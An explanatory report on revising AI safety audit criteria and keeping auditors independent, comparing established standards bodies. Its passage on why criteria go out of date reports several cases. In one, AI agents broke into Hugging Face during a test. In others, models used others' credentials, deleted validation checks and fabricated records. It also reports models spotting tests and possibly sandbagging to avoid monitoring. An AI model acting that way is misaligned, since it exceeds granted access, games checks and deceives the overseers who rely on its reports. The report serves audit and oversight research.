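# How AI safety audit criteria are revised, and whether auditors who work with AI companies stay independent

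## What is an AI safety audit, and what does it judge a company against?

In an AI safety audit, an outside person or organisation examines an AI company's systems and practices, compares them with stated requirements (the audit criteria), and reports a conclusion. Regulators, customers, insurers and the public may use that conclusion, usually because they cannot inspect the systems themselves. Most of the current debate concerns frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. It centres on dangers that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, theft of the model, or behaviour the developer never intended.

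In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) trace standards for auditing computer systems back to at least the 1990s. They count OpenAI's internal checks before the staged release of its language model GPT-2, and testers' attacks on GPT-4, among the later forerunners of AI audits. They say the purposes of an audit are to describe what is going on inside a system and to verify that it meets requirements.

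### One claim and several ways to check it

Suppose a company says its new model cannot help an unskilled person make a chemical weapon. An auditor has to decide what evidence would be enough to accept that claim.

Independent evaluations often start from the company's self-assessment, according to NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US Commerce Department report on AI accountability. This is because the company knows the model better than anyone and can see all the relevant material. But companies may go easier on themselves than an outsider would, and they often keep the results private. If they are forced to publish, they may look less hard for problems.

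A capability test measures what a model can do under set conditions. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier AI companies, describes three types. A relative capability assessment compares models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. A bottleneck assessment targets the particular skills that experts think matter most for causing the harm. A threat simulation acts out a realistic scenario within safe limits. For the weapon claim, a tester might ask the model chemistry questions, then test it on the steps where beginners usually fail, then have volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in task with and without its help.

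Each of these produces a score, and someone still has to work out what it means for safety. Participants in a discussion reported by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, noted that evaluations do not always measure risk, and gave public benchmarks as an example. A model could do well on chemistry questions and still be of little use to someone without a laboratory. It could also do badly because the testers prompted it poorly.

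Red-teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails. Here the red team would try to prompt the model into answering requests it normally refuses. If the model then gives useful help, the claim is false. A failed attempt shows only that this team did not succeed in the time it had.

A company can commit to external red-teaming and still not let outsiders check the rest of its evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed companies' safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers say which risks they test for and what they will do about them. It gave one framework 25% for replication of its tests by third parties. That framework committed to external red-teaming, but not to letting third parties run or audit the company's benchmarks or its studies of how much the model helps a would-be attacker.

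Auditors use all of this as evidence and also check things that no single test covers, such as whether the company tested the same version that customers get, whether the volunteers were really unskilled, and whether the company ran five trials and reported the most flattering one. NTIA would also have auditors check whether someone with enough authority, and no direct part in building the system, reviewed it internally. Manheim and colleagues argue that auditors must examine the development process as well as the product, because some faults, such as tampering with the training data, leave no visible trace in a finished model. They compare AI with drugs and nuclear power, whose safety can't be judged from the end result alone.

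An audit's scope also matters. In a January 2026 proposal for auditing frontier AI companies, Miles Brundage and co-authors warn that an audit can assess a company's best-known product correctly but still misjudge the company as a whole. In the weapon case, the public model might refuse every dangerous request while staff use an internal version with the safeguards off.

The industry itself describes a more modest role for outside checks. In a second report, on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) presents them as a way to confirm or supplement the findings of a company's internal teams "where appropriate". This leaves the company's assessment as the main one, whereas an auditor in the full sense reaches a separate conclusion and is accountable for it.

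### Criteria, procedure and conduct

People use the word "standard" for at least three different things in this field, and it is easy to talk at cross purposes.

The criteria state what the company has to achieve. In the weapon case, a criterion might be that the model gives an unskilled person no meaningful help beyond what a search engine already offers. The procedure is how the auditor gathers evidence on that point, including the number of volunteers, the version of the model and the number of hours. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers third-party evaluators guidance on procedure. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya. A conduct standard governs the auditor's behaviour, such as what access to insist on, which conflicts of interest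 to disclose and who may change the report. An early example is the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and bans payment that depends on the result.

Manheim and colleagues similarly distinguish auditing standards from standards for audits, and write that neither has to involve regulation. An audit can be sound in one respect and worthless in another. A careful auditor with no conflicts of interest can apply a criterion so weak that every company passes, and even a demanding criterion does little good if the auditor hopes to work for the company later.

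BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* explains that ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside traditional financial audits, already separates five roles. The responsible party owns what is being examined, and in the invented case this is the AI company. The measurer compares it with the criteria, and could be the company itself or perhaps a laboratory that ran the volunteer trial. The engaging party commissions the work and could be a regulator or the company. The practitioner is the auditor, and the intended users are the people the conclusion is meant for.

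An auditor can take criteria from law, industry practice or the company's own safety framework. A company that promises very little can easily pass an audit against its own framework. Brundage and co-authors therefore want auditors to apply outside standards as well as check the company's claims, but they found in January 2026 that no generally accepted set of criteria for frontier AI was detailed enough for this purpose.

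### Rules and principles

Criteria are broadly either rules or principles. A rule specifies a test and the result needed to pass, such as "run test X and score below Y". For the weapon claim, a hypothetical rule might have 100 volunteers with no chemistry training attempt a harmless stand-in task, half using the model and half using only a search engine. The model would pass if the volunteers using it completed at most five percentage points more of the steps than the others. A principle specifies the outcome but leaves the method open. For the same claim, it might require the company to show that the model does not raise the risk of an unskilled person making a chemical weapon above an acceptable level.

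The rule is much easier to check. Two auditors who follow it should get similar answers, and the company knows in advance what it has to do. The rule also protects the auditor. One organisation told NTIA that if AI auditors could be liable for false assurance, as financial auditors are, their audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. But a model can pass the test and still be dangerous. The volunteers may have had only an afternoon to test it, while a determined person would have six months. Or the company may since have given the model new tools, which is one reason criteria like this go out of date quickly.

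A principle still applies when the technology changes. But somebody has to decide what "acceptable" means and how much evidence is enough, and two honest auditors may disagree. The company can also dispute each piece of evidence in a way that it can't dispute a number. NTIA therefore asks auditors to disclose their scope and methods, especially where they weigh many factors without an agreed standard. Even with disclosure, an audit based on principles depends more on the auditor's judgement, and so on anything that might bias it.

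Regulators can combine the two forms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, does this in its independence rule for company auditors, as Munter (2022) describes in *The Critical Importance of the General Standard of Auditor Independence*. The rule first sets a general standard, that the auditor must be capable of objective and impartial judgement, and then lists circumstances that plainly violate it. An auditor who avoids everything on the list can still fail the general standard. Munter, then the SEC's acting chief accountant, complained that some firms had slipped into "checklist compliance" and ignored the general standard. The SEC can bring a case under the general standard alone, though by Munter's count it had brought only four such cases in the previous decade.

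### Independence in fact and in appearance

The two halves of the SEC's general standard cover independence in fact and independence in appearance. Auditors are independent in fact if their judgement is free of bias from ties to the company, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider would have no good reason to suspect such bias.

An auditor's actual independence can differ from how independent they appear. An auditor whose oldest friend runs the company's weapons testing might judge the evidence fairly, but outsiders would be right to worry. Another auditor might have no visible connection to the company but secretly hope for a job there.

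An auditor's appearance of independence matters because it is usually the only part of independence that anyone can check. As the SEC explained when it revised its rule in 2000, nobody can observe a state of mind directly, so a regulator generally has to infer it from external facts.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which writes standards for government audits, describes the outsider in this test as a reasonable third party who has the skill and knowledge to assess the auditor's work and who weighs all the relevant facts, including any safeguards. Suspicion based on ignorance of those facts does not count. GAO also requires auditors to be independent of the party responsible for the subject matter, whoever commissioned the work. If a regulator hires the auditor in the weapon case, the auditor must still be independent of the AI company.

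Two of the threats to independence that GAO lists apply directly to audits that involve close cooperation. A familiarity threat arises from a close or long relationship with the people under audit. A self-review threat arises when auditors judge something they helped produce.

Both issues arise in the weapon case. Suppose the auditor spends three months working with the company's safety team and discovers that the volunteers in the original trial used a version of the model that refused most chemistry questions. The trial therefore measured the refusals and gave little evidence of what the model could do for someone who got past them. The auditor now knows that a better criterion would require a second trial with the safeguards off, which an outsider reading the published score would probably never have learned. But by this time the auditor has friends on the safety team. If the team asks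 for help designing the second trial and the auditor agrees, the auditor will have to assess their own work in next year's audit.

Auditors learn which criteria are worth having largely by working closely with companies, but that closeness may bias them, so the revision of audit criteria is tied to the independence of auditors. GAO treats such relationships as threats to independence that auditors should evaluate and, where possible, reduce. How often they distort an audit is an empirical question.

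### How much an audit takes on trust

Even an unbiased auditor cannot check everything, so Brundage and co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much checking lies behind a conclusion. The levels measure confidence in a finding, whether the finding is good or bad. For example, an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasibility as of January 2026 |
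|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model and a small amount of internal information | Most of what the company says | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; internal safety documents, samples of logs, interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
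| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Very difficult; possibly early 2027 if investment began soon |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | That no evasion technique exists which the designers have failed to foresee, and that well-studied cryptography holds | Infeasible; possibly late 2027 if investment began soon |

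At AAL-1, the auditor of the weapon claim would run some private tests, read documents the company supplied and interview a few people. This could expose an obvious flaw, but it would miss an undisclosed model or a dangerous ability that takes skill to bring out. Brundage and co-authors place a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, in this category. METR reviewed the AI company Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat a sample of the company's own tests and check that the audited model is the one the company sells. This should catch sloppiness and selective reporting, though probably not a determined fraud.

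The two upper levels are designed for cases where the company may be lying. An AAL-3 auditor would watch major training runs and releases as they happen. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant to convince even a party, such as a rival government, that assumes the company will cheat whenever it can.

Brundage and co-authors recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year, but they call these estimates very uncertain.

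At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word but spends more time with its staff, and an AAL-3 engagement lasts for years. GAO lists a long association between senior auditors and the organisation they audit as a familiarity threat to independence. The proposal partly addresses this with stricter conduct rules at each level. Cooling-off periods apply from AAL-2 when people move between auditor and company, funding must come from someone other than the company at AAL-3, and several separately chosen teams check the same claims at AAL-4.

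## Why do audit criteria for AI need revising so often?

An audit describes a company at the time of the audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that parts of an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them, and because people change how they use them. Audit criteria also go out of date, but usually for other reasons, and they need a different remedy.

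### Expired conclusions and obsolete criteria

A conclusion expires when the system or its surroundings change enough that the conclusion may no longer hold. Suppose a model passes an auditor's volunteer trial for the chemical weapon claim in March, and in May the company lets the model search scientific papers. Nobody now knows whether the March finding still holds, so the company needs a new audit. Repeating the trial on the new version would settle the question, because the trial is still as good a measure as it was before.

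An audit criterion becomes obsolete when it no longer distinguishes safe practice from unsafe practice. For example, suppose newer models can tell that a harmless stand-in task is a test, and hold back. A careless company's model would then pass along with a careful company's. Repeating the trial would produce the same misleading pass, so someone would have to write a new standard.

If a criterion is obsolete, repeating the audit won't correct the error, and the company's new certificate will be as worthless as the old one. But if a standards body rewrites the criterion every time a product changes, nobody can compare this year's results with last year's.

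An audit's conclusion can become outdated even if the audited organisation has changed nothing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recently advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A firm that had not changed its network since a 2025 review would still need a new review, because attackers' tools had improved.

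### Tests that models have outgrown

Saturation is the easiest cause of obsolescence to measure. A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how fast this can happen. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports having forecast a top score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most forecasts on the same panel. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

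The same thing has happened to a test that, unlike FrontierMath, measures safety. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, the British institute's hardest cyber range, which is a simulated computer network that models try to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier range, which imitated a small and weakly defended network. Zero Energy had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to do this, according to Engadget. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took a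 little over five hours and cost about $50.

A result like this is very informative the first time because it shows that the capability exists, but the test would soon be useless as a pass mark. If a criterion required models to fail Zero Energy, both new models would breach it, and their successors probably would too, regardless of their developers' safeguards. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the scores don't measure how well those safeguards work. A useful criterion would now have to cover the safeguards.

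Low scores can also make a model seem further from a limit than it is. Todd points out that on a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. On such a trend, a model that scores 5% on a test with a limit of 20% is only two doublings away. An audit criterion with a fixed limit therefore needs a review date well before models are likely to reach that limit.

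### Leaked questions and limits that become targets

Test material can also leak into a model's training data. Manheim and colleagues note that a model need not have seen the exact questions, because similar ones may be enough for it to "study for the test". They add that when companies retrain systems on recent public data, any public knowledge of a test could compromise that test to some extent. They give no figures for how often this happens.

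Leaked test questions make a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, but safer than it is on a test of good behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. The second error is worse for an auditor to miss. Keeping the questions secret helps, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the test is any good.

Companies can also optimise for a measure without seeing the questions. Manheim and colleagues cite Shorrock's Law of Limits, which says that a maximum set by regulation often becomes a target. If complying has any downside for the company, it has a reason to get as close to the limit as it can without crossing it. The invented weapon rule allows a difference of five percentage points between the two groups of volunteers. A company whose model adds two points could loosen safeguards that annoy its customers until the figure reaches 4.9, which would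 make the model more dangerous while still complying with the rule.

A company can also pass a fixed limit by luck. If volunteers' scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and each group has 50 people, the difference between the groups' averages has a standard error of about 4 points. A model that truly adds 8 points would then fall under the limit by chance about 23% of the time. If the company could run five trials and report only the best, it would pass about 72% of the time. Requiring companies to register and report every trial would remove most of this advantage without changing the limit.

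Similarly, training away each failure that an audit finds improves the score but leaves much of the danger. Manheim and colleagues argue that the underlying ability often survives, and that a user can recover it through clever prompting or further training.

### New uses, and the case against static standards

Manheim and colleagues argue that any standard fixed in advance is unlikely to be sufficient a year later. Products change quickly. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and gained the ability to accept images, then to produce them. Models can also develop abilities that nobody predicted. Image generators became able to write readable text inside pictures, so auditors may have to check them for biased language, previously a concern for chatbots. People find new uses for existing models, too. In early 2023 AutoGPT, a program that combines several copies of a language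 model to carry out multi-step plans, turned systems that only produced text into something like agents. Manheim and colleagues say no internal audit had tested for this beforehand. Risks also change as other technology advances, so a model that poses no bioweapon risk today may pose one once biological design tools improve.

Some of this evidence shows only that an audit's conclusions go out of date. When a company replaces one chatbot model with a better one, the auditor can repeat the old tests. AutoGPT is better evidence that the criteria themselves need revising. Criteria written for a chatbot assume that a person reads each answer before anything happens, so repeating the old tests would not have revealed what an agent like AutoGPT might do on its own.

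They argue from examples like these and from comparisons with other industries, but do not measure whether audits against regularly revised standards catch more problems than audits against fixed ones. They also concede that changing rules can leave companies with incoherent or conflicting requirements, which is partly why they want a standing board to make the revisions. A badly chosen principle can also be as static as a rule.

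New risks have since appeared at stages that older criteria may not cover. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets different protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. An incident in July 2026 shows why: during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the models had become focused on solving the evaluation and tried to get information about it. A criterion that covered only released products would not have applied to this test.

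### Better ways of looking

Sometimes a criterion becomes outdated only because a better method is available. OpenAI now gives large amounts of computing power to auditing agents, which are AI systems that search for failures in other models. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that these agents found models that had used other people's credentials to complete tasks, removed validation checks that were blocking them, and fabricated records without telling the user. If a criterion required only a fixed set of test questions, a company could meet it without looking for any of these behaviors.

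The case for revision is weaker here than with a saturated test. The old questions may still catch some bad models, and the new method costs more and may give different results when different auditors use it. A standards body would have to decide when the method is reliable enough to require, and until then it could accept the results as extra evidence.

### Models that recognise a test

The most awkward problem for any criterion based on behaviour is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. If the model then behaves differently, the results may overstate or understate how often it would misbehave in real use.

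Anthropic looks for this awareness with tools that read a model's internal states, as cheema explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The company found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Mythos 5.2 may have recognised tests in more than 43% of the transcripts, because a model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion.

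A study by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that all six models it examined did worse on a test of whether they respect warnings than in similar real situations, taken from anonymised logs of OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. Infobae reports that the gap ranged from 10 to 37 percentage points, and that the models' reasoning described the situation as a test in 57–84% of test cases and 5–24% of real ones. These results go against the natural assumption that models behave better when they think someone is watching.

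The likely explanation is that the models misidentified the test's purpose. They succeeded 61% of the time when they identified it as a test of whether they heed warnings, and 23% of the time when they mistook it for the opposite, a test of whether they resist malicious instructions planted in their material. The researchers caution that the test cases match real cases only roughly and that six models are a small sample.

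This is harder for an auditor to correct than a consistent bias, because the error seems to depend on what each model believes about each test. A standards body could raise the pass mark by 20 points if every model behaved 20 points better under test, but no fixed correction works for an error that varies. Models may also "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, on tests of dangerous capabilities. Business Standard reports that Anthropic considers this possible, either because humans instruct the model to do it or because the model chooses to, for instance to avoid closer monitoring. A low score could therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that it is hiding it.

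cheema complains that Anthropic measures how often awareness occurs but gives little or no estimate of how much it changes behaviour, or in which direction. An auditor would need that second number to decide how far to trust a score.

Test results still have some value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue a long-term goal. Mallen also said it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the test settings. A criterion that relies on scores therefore needs separate evidence that the model behaves similarly in ordinary use.

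### One criterion in successive forms

These pressures have changed the simple criterion that a model is safe enough if it fails at dangerous tasks in testing. Companies' public documents since 2023 show the steps in this change, although they describe the companies' own practice rather than requirements imposed by an outside auditor.

In December 2023, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which went beyond ordinary tests. According to Manheim and colleagues, OpenAI intended to train private copies of its models towards dangerous uses to find out how capable they could become. If a model proved too risky, OpenAI would add safeguards until it could argue that the risk had fallen below its own threshold. The safety claim had shifted from "the model cannot do this" to "the model cannot do this with our safeguards on". Manheim and colleagues objected that the company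 set the threshold itself and used failed tests as a step in development.

According to Business Standard's coverage of Anthropic's 2026 risk report, the company now builds some test scenarios from real internal transcripts to make them more realistic. The newspaper adds that Anthropic does not think this is enough and intends to keep parallel lines of argument so that its safety case does not depend on behavioural tests alone.

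On 3 December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* set out three sources of evidence: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring of models during training and deployment (including use inside the company), and adversarial auditing. According to Infobae, OpenAI does not rely on fixed tests alone because a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. Models can detect even a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers.

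By this stage the criterion is closer to "the company can show, from several kinds of evidence, that the model behaves acceptably in training, in internal use and under attack". Auditors can't check that from a table of scores, and most of the evidence is inside the company, so they need deeper access. The tests need auditing too. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, announced in November 2026, in which staff of the non-profit evaluator are to work at OpenAI and assess how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

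This version may also need revising. Much of the evidence from training and internal use comes from monitors, often other AI models, that read an agent's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such monitoring work are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated seven months earlier. Any criterion that accepts a clean monitoring record as evidence of safety should also require proof that the monitor would have caught a problem.

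### How often to audit

Some audit conclusions expire, so Brundage and colleagues propose checking things as often as their rate of change requires. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, in depth at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Automated tools would continuously monitor things that can change overnight, such as the behaviour of the interface that connects customers' software to the model.

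Each finding would also list the assumptions it depends on, and would lapse automatically if an important one no longer held. The weapon finding, for example, might apply only to a named version of the model, with its refusals switched on and no access to laboratory software. If the company added such access, anyone relying on the certificate would see that the finding no longer applied, because nobody had checked whether the change made the model dangerous.

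Auditors would currently struggle to keep up with this schedule. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate its Astra model before release but got four. Under the AEF-1 conduct standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. That is four weeks, so by Brundage and colleagues' estimate, some conclusions could become misleading before the auditor had finished writing them up. Frequent checks will therefore have to be largely automated or very narrow.

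Another objection is that "material change" has no agreed definition. A new model clearly counts, but it is much less clear whether reworded standing instructions do, or a price cut that lets an attacker afford ten times as many attempts. Under a broad definition, even a safety fix could void the certificate, so a company might delay the fix to stay certified. Under a narrow one, a company could make a large change in small steps without triggering a review.

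Listing the assumptions in advance helps because the auditor can then define a material change as one that breaks any of them. But this only works for changes the auditor anticipated, and the company will usually know about a change first. The company must therefore have a duty to report changes even when it believes they are harmless, and someone else must decide whether they are.

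## How do established standards bodies revise their rules?

Standards bodies in other fields revise their rules at very different speeds. The group that sets rules for website certificates can finalize a change in just over six weeks. The payment card industry took more than seven years to get from its first request for comments on a new security standard to full enforcement. Written procedures explain only part of this gap, and much also depends on who controls the body and how much warning it gives those who must comply.

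Six examples show the range of established standards bodies. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created after the Enron scandal, writes standards for auditors of listed companies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes voluntary standards on many subjects, including how organisations should manage information security. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) writes fire and electrical codes that many US states and cities turn into law. The PCI Security Standards Council, founded by the big card companies, maintains the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) for businesses that handle card payments. The CA/Browser Forum brings together browser makers and certificate authorities, the companies that issue the digital certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Euro NCAP crash-tests new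 cars and gives them up to five stars.

The PCAOB mostly writes procedures and conduct standards for auditors. The other five mostly write criteria for businesses, buildings or cars.

| Body | Who may propose a change | Who decides | Length of a normal revision | Urgent changes | Transition period | Results under the old version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB | Its board and staff, after public input | Five board members, then the SEC | Varies widely; about six months for a 2026 amendment | Staff guidance, which explains standards but cannot change them | Set for each standard | An audit report stands under the rules in force at the time |
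| ISO | National members, committee secretariats and partner organisations | National members, one vote each | 18–36 months; review at least every five years | Short amendments between editions | Often three years for certified management systems | Certificates lapse when the transition ends |
| NFPA | Anyone | Technical committee, members on contested motions, then a Standards Council | About two years, in a three- to five-year cycle | Tentative interim amendment | Depends on when a state or city adopts the new code | Existing buildings usually stay under the earlier code |
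| PCI DSS | Working groups and committees; others may suggest | Committees of card companies, with a vote by advisers | More than four years for version 4.0 | Clerical corrections skip public comment | Two years for version 4.0, three for most new requirements | Attestations last 12 months |
| CA/Browser Forum | Any voting member, with two others endorsing | Certificate companies and browser makers, voting separately | 44 days at the least; 105 for a major 2025 ballot | None in the voting rules, but a browser maker can act alone | Set in each ballot | Certificates run to their expiry date |
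| Euro NCAP | Members and technical working groups | Member governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and insurers | Three years | Corrections to test protocols | New protocols come out before the year they apply | Ratings keep their test year and expire after about six years |

ISO's committees must review every standard at least once every five years and then confirm, revise or withdraw it. Regular review prevents outright neglect, although a committee can confirm an ageing text unchanged. A full draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO does not certify organisations itself. When it published a new edition of ISO/IEC 27001, its information security standard, in October 2022, the body that coordinates accreditation gave certified organisations three years to switch, and certificates under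 the 2013 edition stopped being valid after 31 October 2025.

NFPA has the most developed emergency procedure of the six. Its committees can pass a tentative interim amendment between editions if three-quarters of the committee agree that the change is technically right and, in a separate vote, three-quarters agree that it is an emergency. The second vote prevents members from using the emergency procedure for a change that is merely popular. The amendment applies only until the next edition, when it becomes an ordinary proposal and goes through full consultation.

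Euro NCAP deals with old results by dating them. A five-star rating refers to the tests of a particular year, so it isn't directly comparable with a rating from ten years later. The Fiat Punto earned five stars in 2005 but none when Euro NCAP retested it in 2017, while it was still on sale. The rating fell mostly because Euro NCAP had raised its requirements several times while the Punto had changed little.

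### Seven years to replace a payment card standard

PCI DSS sets out how shops, payment processors and others must protect card data. Some hire an outside assessor approved by the PCI Security Standards Council, and others fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. In the Council's *Now is the time for organizations to adopt the future-dated requirements* (2024), Michael Aminzade of the assessment company VikingCloud calls version 4.0 the first major update in over a decade.

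The PCI Security Standards Council first asked for comments in late 2017, on the version of its standard then in force. In earlier revisions it had sought comments only at that stage. This time, according to the trade magazine Digital Transactions, it also planned to show stakeholders drafts of the new standard, with comment rounds in October 2019 and mid-2020. It published version 4.0 on 31 March 2022. The Council's *Request for Comments (RFC) Process for PCI Security Standards* (2021) requires at least two 30-day comment rounds for a major revision, which account for about two months of the more than four years between the first request and publication.

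Organisations had two deadlines for moving to PCI DSS v4.0, which the PCI Security Standards Council's *Countdown to PCI DSS v4.0* explained shortly before the standard was published. Until 31 March 2024, they could be assessed against either the old version or the new one. Most of the new requirements were also future-dated, meaning that their text was final but assessors would not enforce them until 31 March 2025. Until then, the Council described them as best practice. Slides by Sutcliffe (2023), *PCI DSS v4.0 Part 3*, count 64 new requirements, 53 for everyone and 11 more for service providers. Of these, 13 applied immediately in any version 4.0 assessment and 51 were future-dated.

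Suppose a shop had its yearly assessment in May. In May 2023 it could still use version 3.2.1. In May 2024 it had to use version 4.0 and meet whichever of the 13 immediate requirements applied to it, but it did not yet have to meet the other 51. In May 2025 the assessor would check all the requirements that applied to the shop, including any of those 51.

A shop with a different assessment date could go longer without being checked. The assessment company usd told customers that an attestation under version 3.2.1 stayed valid for 12 months if they completed it by 31 March 2024. A shop could finish an assessment under the old version on 30 March 2024 and one under the new version on 30 March 2025, a day before the future-dated requirements took effect. If the second attestation also lasted a year, nobody would check the shop against those 51 requirements until spring 2026, four years after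 they were published. The shop would still have had to meet them from 31 March 2025.

The PCI Security Standards Council lets the card brands and acquirers (the banks that process payments for merchants) decide what happens if an organisation's assessment is unfinished when the old version of PCI DSS retires (*What should an entity do if its PCI DSS assessment will not*, 2024). They run the compliance programmes, so one might give a merchant with a late report an extension while another refuses.

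Sutcliffe also wrote in the slides that the dates would not change. They didn't, but some of the requirements changed before the final deadline. In June 2024 the Council issued version 4.0.1 as a limited revision, a category it reserves for clarifications. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2024), the revision neither added nor removed requirements. But it restored the version 3.2.1 wording on software updates, under which the 30-day deadline for installing them covers only critical vulnerabilities. This makes the rule meaningfully easier to meet for a business with many less serious flaws to fix.

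A larger change came in January 2025, two months before the final deadline. It concerned a questionnaire for merchants that keep no card data on their own systems because another company handles the payments. The Council removed two payment-page security requirements that were not yet mandatory, along with a risk analysis that supported one of them. Merchants instead had to confirm that their site was not susceptible to script attacks that could affect their online shop. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Important updates announced for merchants validating to Self-Assessment Questionnaire A* (2025) attributes the decision to a review of stakeholders' feedback.

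This replaced specific rules with something close to a principle, and the merchant judges whether it has met it. The change may have been sensible, since a small shop that has handed its payments to a specialist may not be able to carry out technical checks on payment pages. But the shops that prepared early had spent money on something they no longer needed, so those that waited were better off. If a body does this often, organisations will learn to leave future-dated requirements until the last moment.

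The card companies have the final say. When version 4.0 came out, a committee of founding members, strategic members and employees of the PCI Security Standards Council steered the work, according to the Merchant Advisory Group's *Standards and specification bodies that matter to payments* (2022). The Council first published its approval procedure in January 2023, too late for version 4.0. The current edition, *Standards Development Policy* (2026), requires two committees of founding and strategic members to approve a major revision, which then goes to a Board of Advisors drawn from merchants, banks, vendors and others who pay to take part.

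The advisers have limited power to block a revision. A "no" vote counts only if it comes with specific reasons and the changes that would turn it into a "yes"; otherwise the Council treats it as an abstention. In the first ballot, a revision passes with a simple majority of the votes that count. If it fails, the Executive Committee can amend it and hold a second ballot, in which it passes unless at least 67% of all eligible advisers reject it with acceptable comments. With 60 advisers, rejection would take 41 valid votes. Even then, the Executive Committee could publish the revision by a unanimous vote, though it would have to give the advisers its reasons.

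Requiring reasons for a "no" discourages members from blocking a change without explanation and gives the drafters reasons they can respond to. But an adviser who thinks the whole revision is a mistake may have no amendment to offer. The policy also rules out comments that are mainly commercial, so a merchant who mainly objects to the cost would have to find a technical objection.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) invited views between 3 June and 20 July on whether to revise version 4.0.1 of its standard, and on whether any requirements need attention because of AI. Each company could submit at most 50 comments and had to accept a non-disclosure agreement first. Participants can see one another's comments and the Council's responses through its portal, but the public cannot. The Council once expected to update the standard much more often.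 The Green Sheet's *Security standards lifecycle extended* (2010) reported that the Council had lengthened the cycle from two years to three, largely because its members asked for the change.

### Separate votes for certificate companies and browser makers

A website's certificate confirms that whoever runs the site controls its domain name. Certificate authorities check this before issuing the certificate, and browsers warn users away from sites without a valid one. The CA/Browser Forum writes the baseline requirements for certificate authorities, and browser makers include them in their conditions for trusting an authority. The Forum is a voluntary group, and its *Bylaws* state that it has "no regulatory or industry powers". Its rules have force because website operators won't buy certificates from an authority that browsers do not trust.

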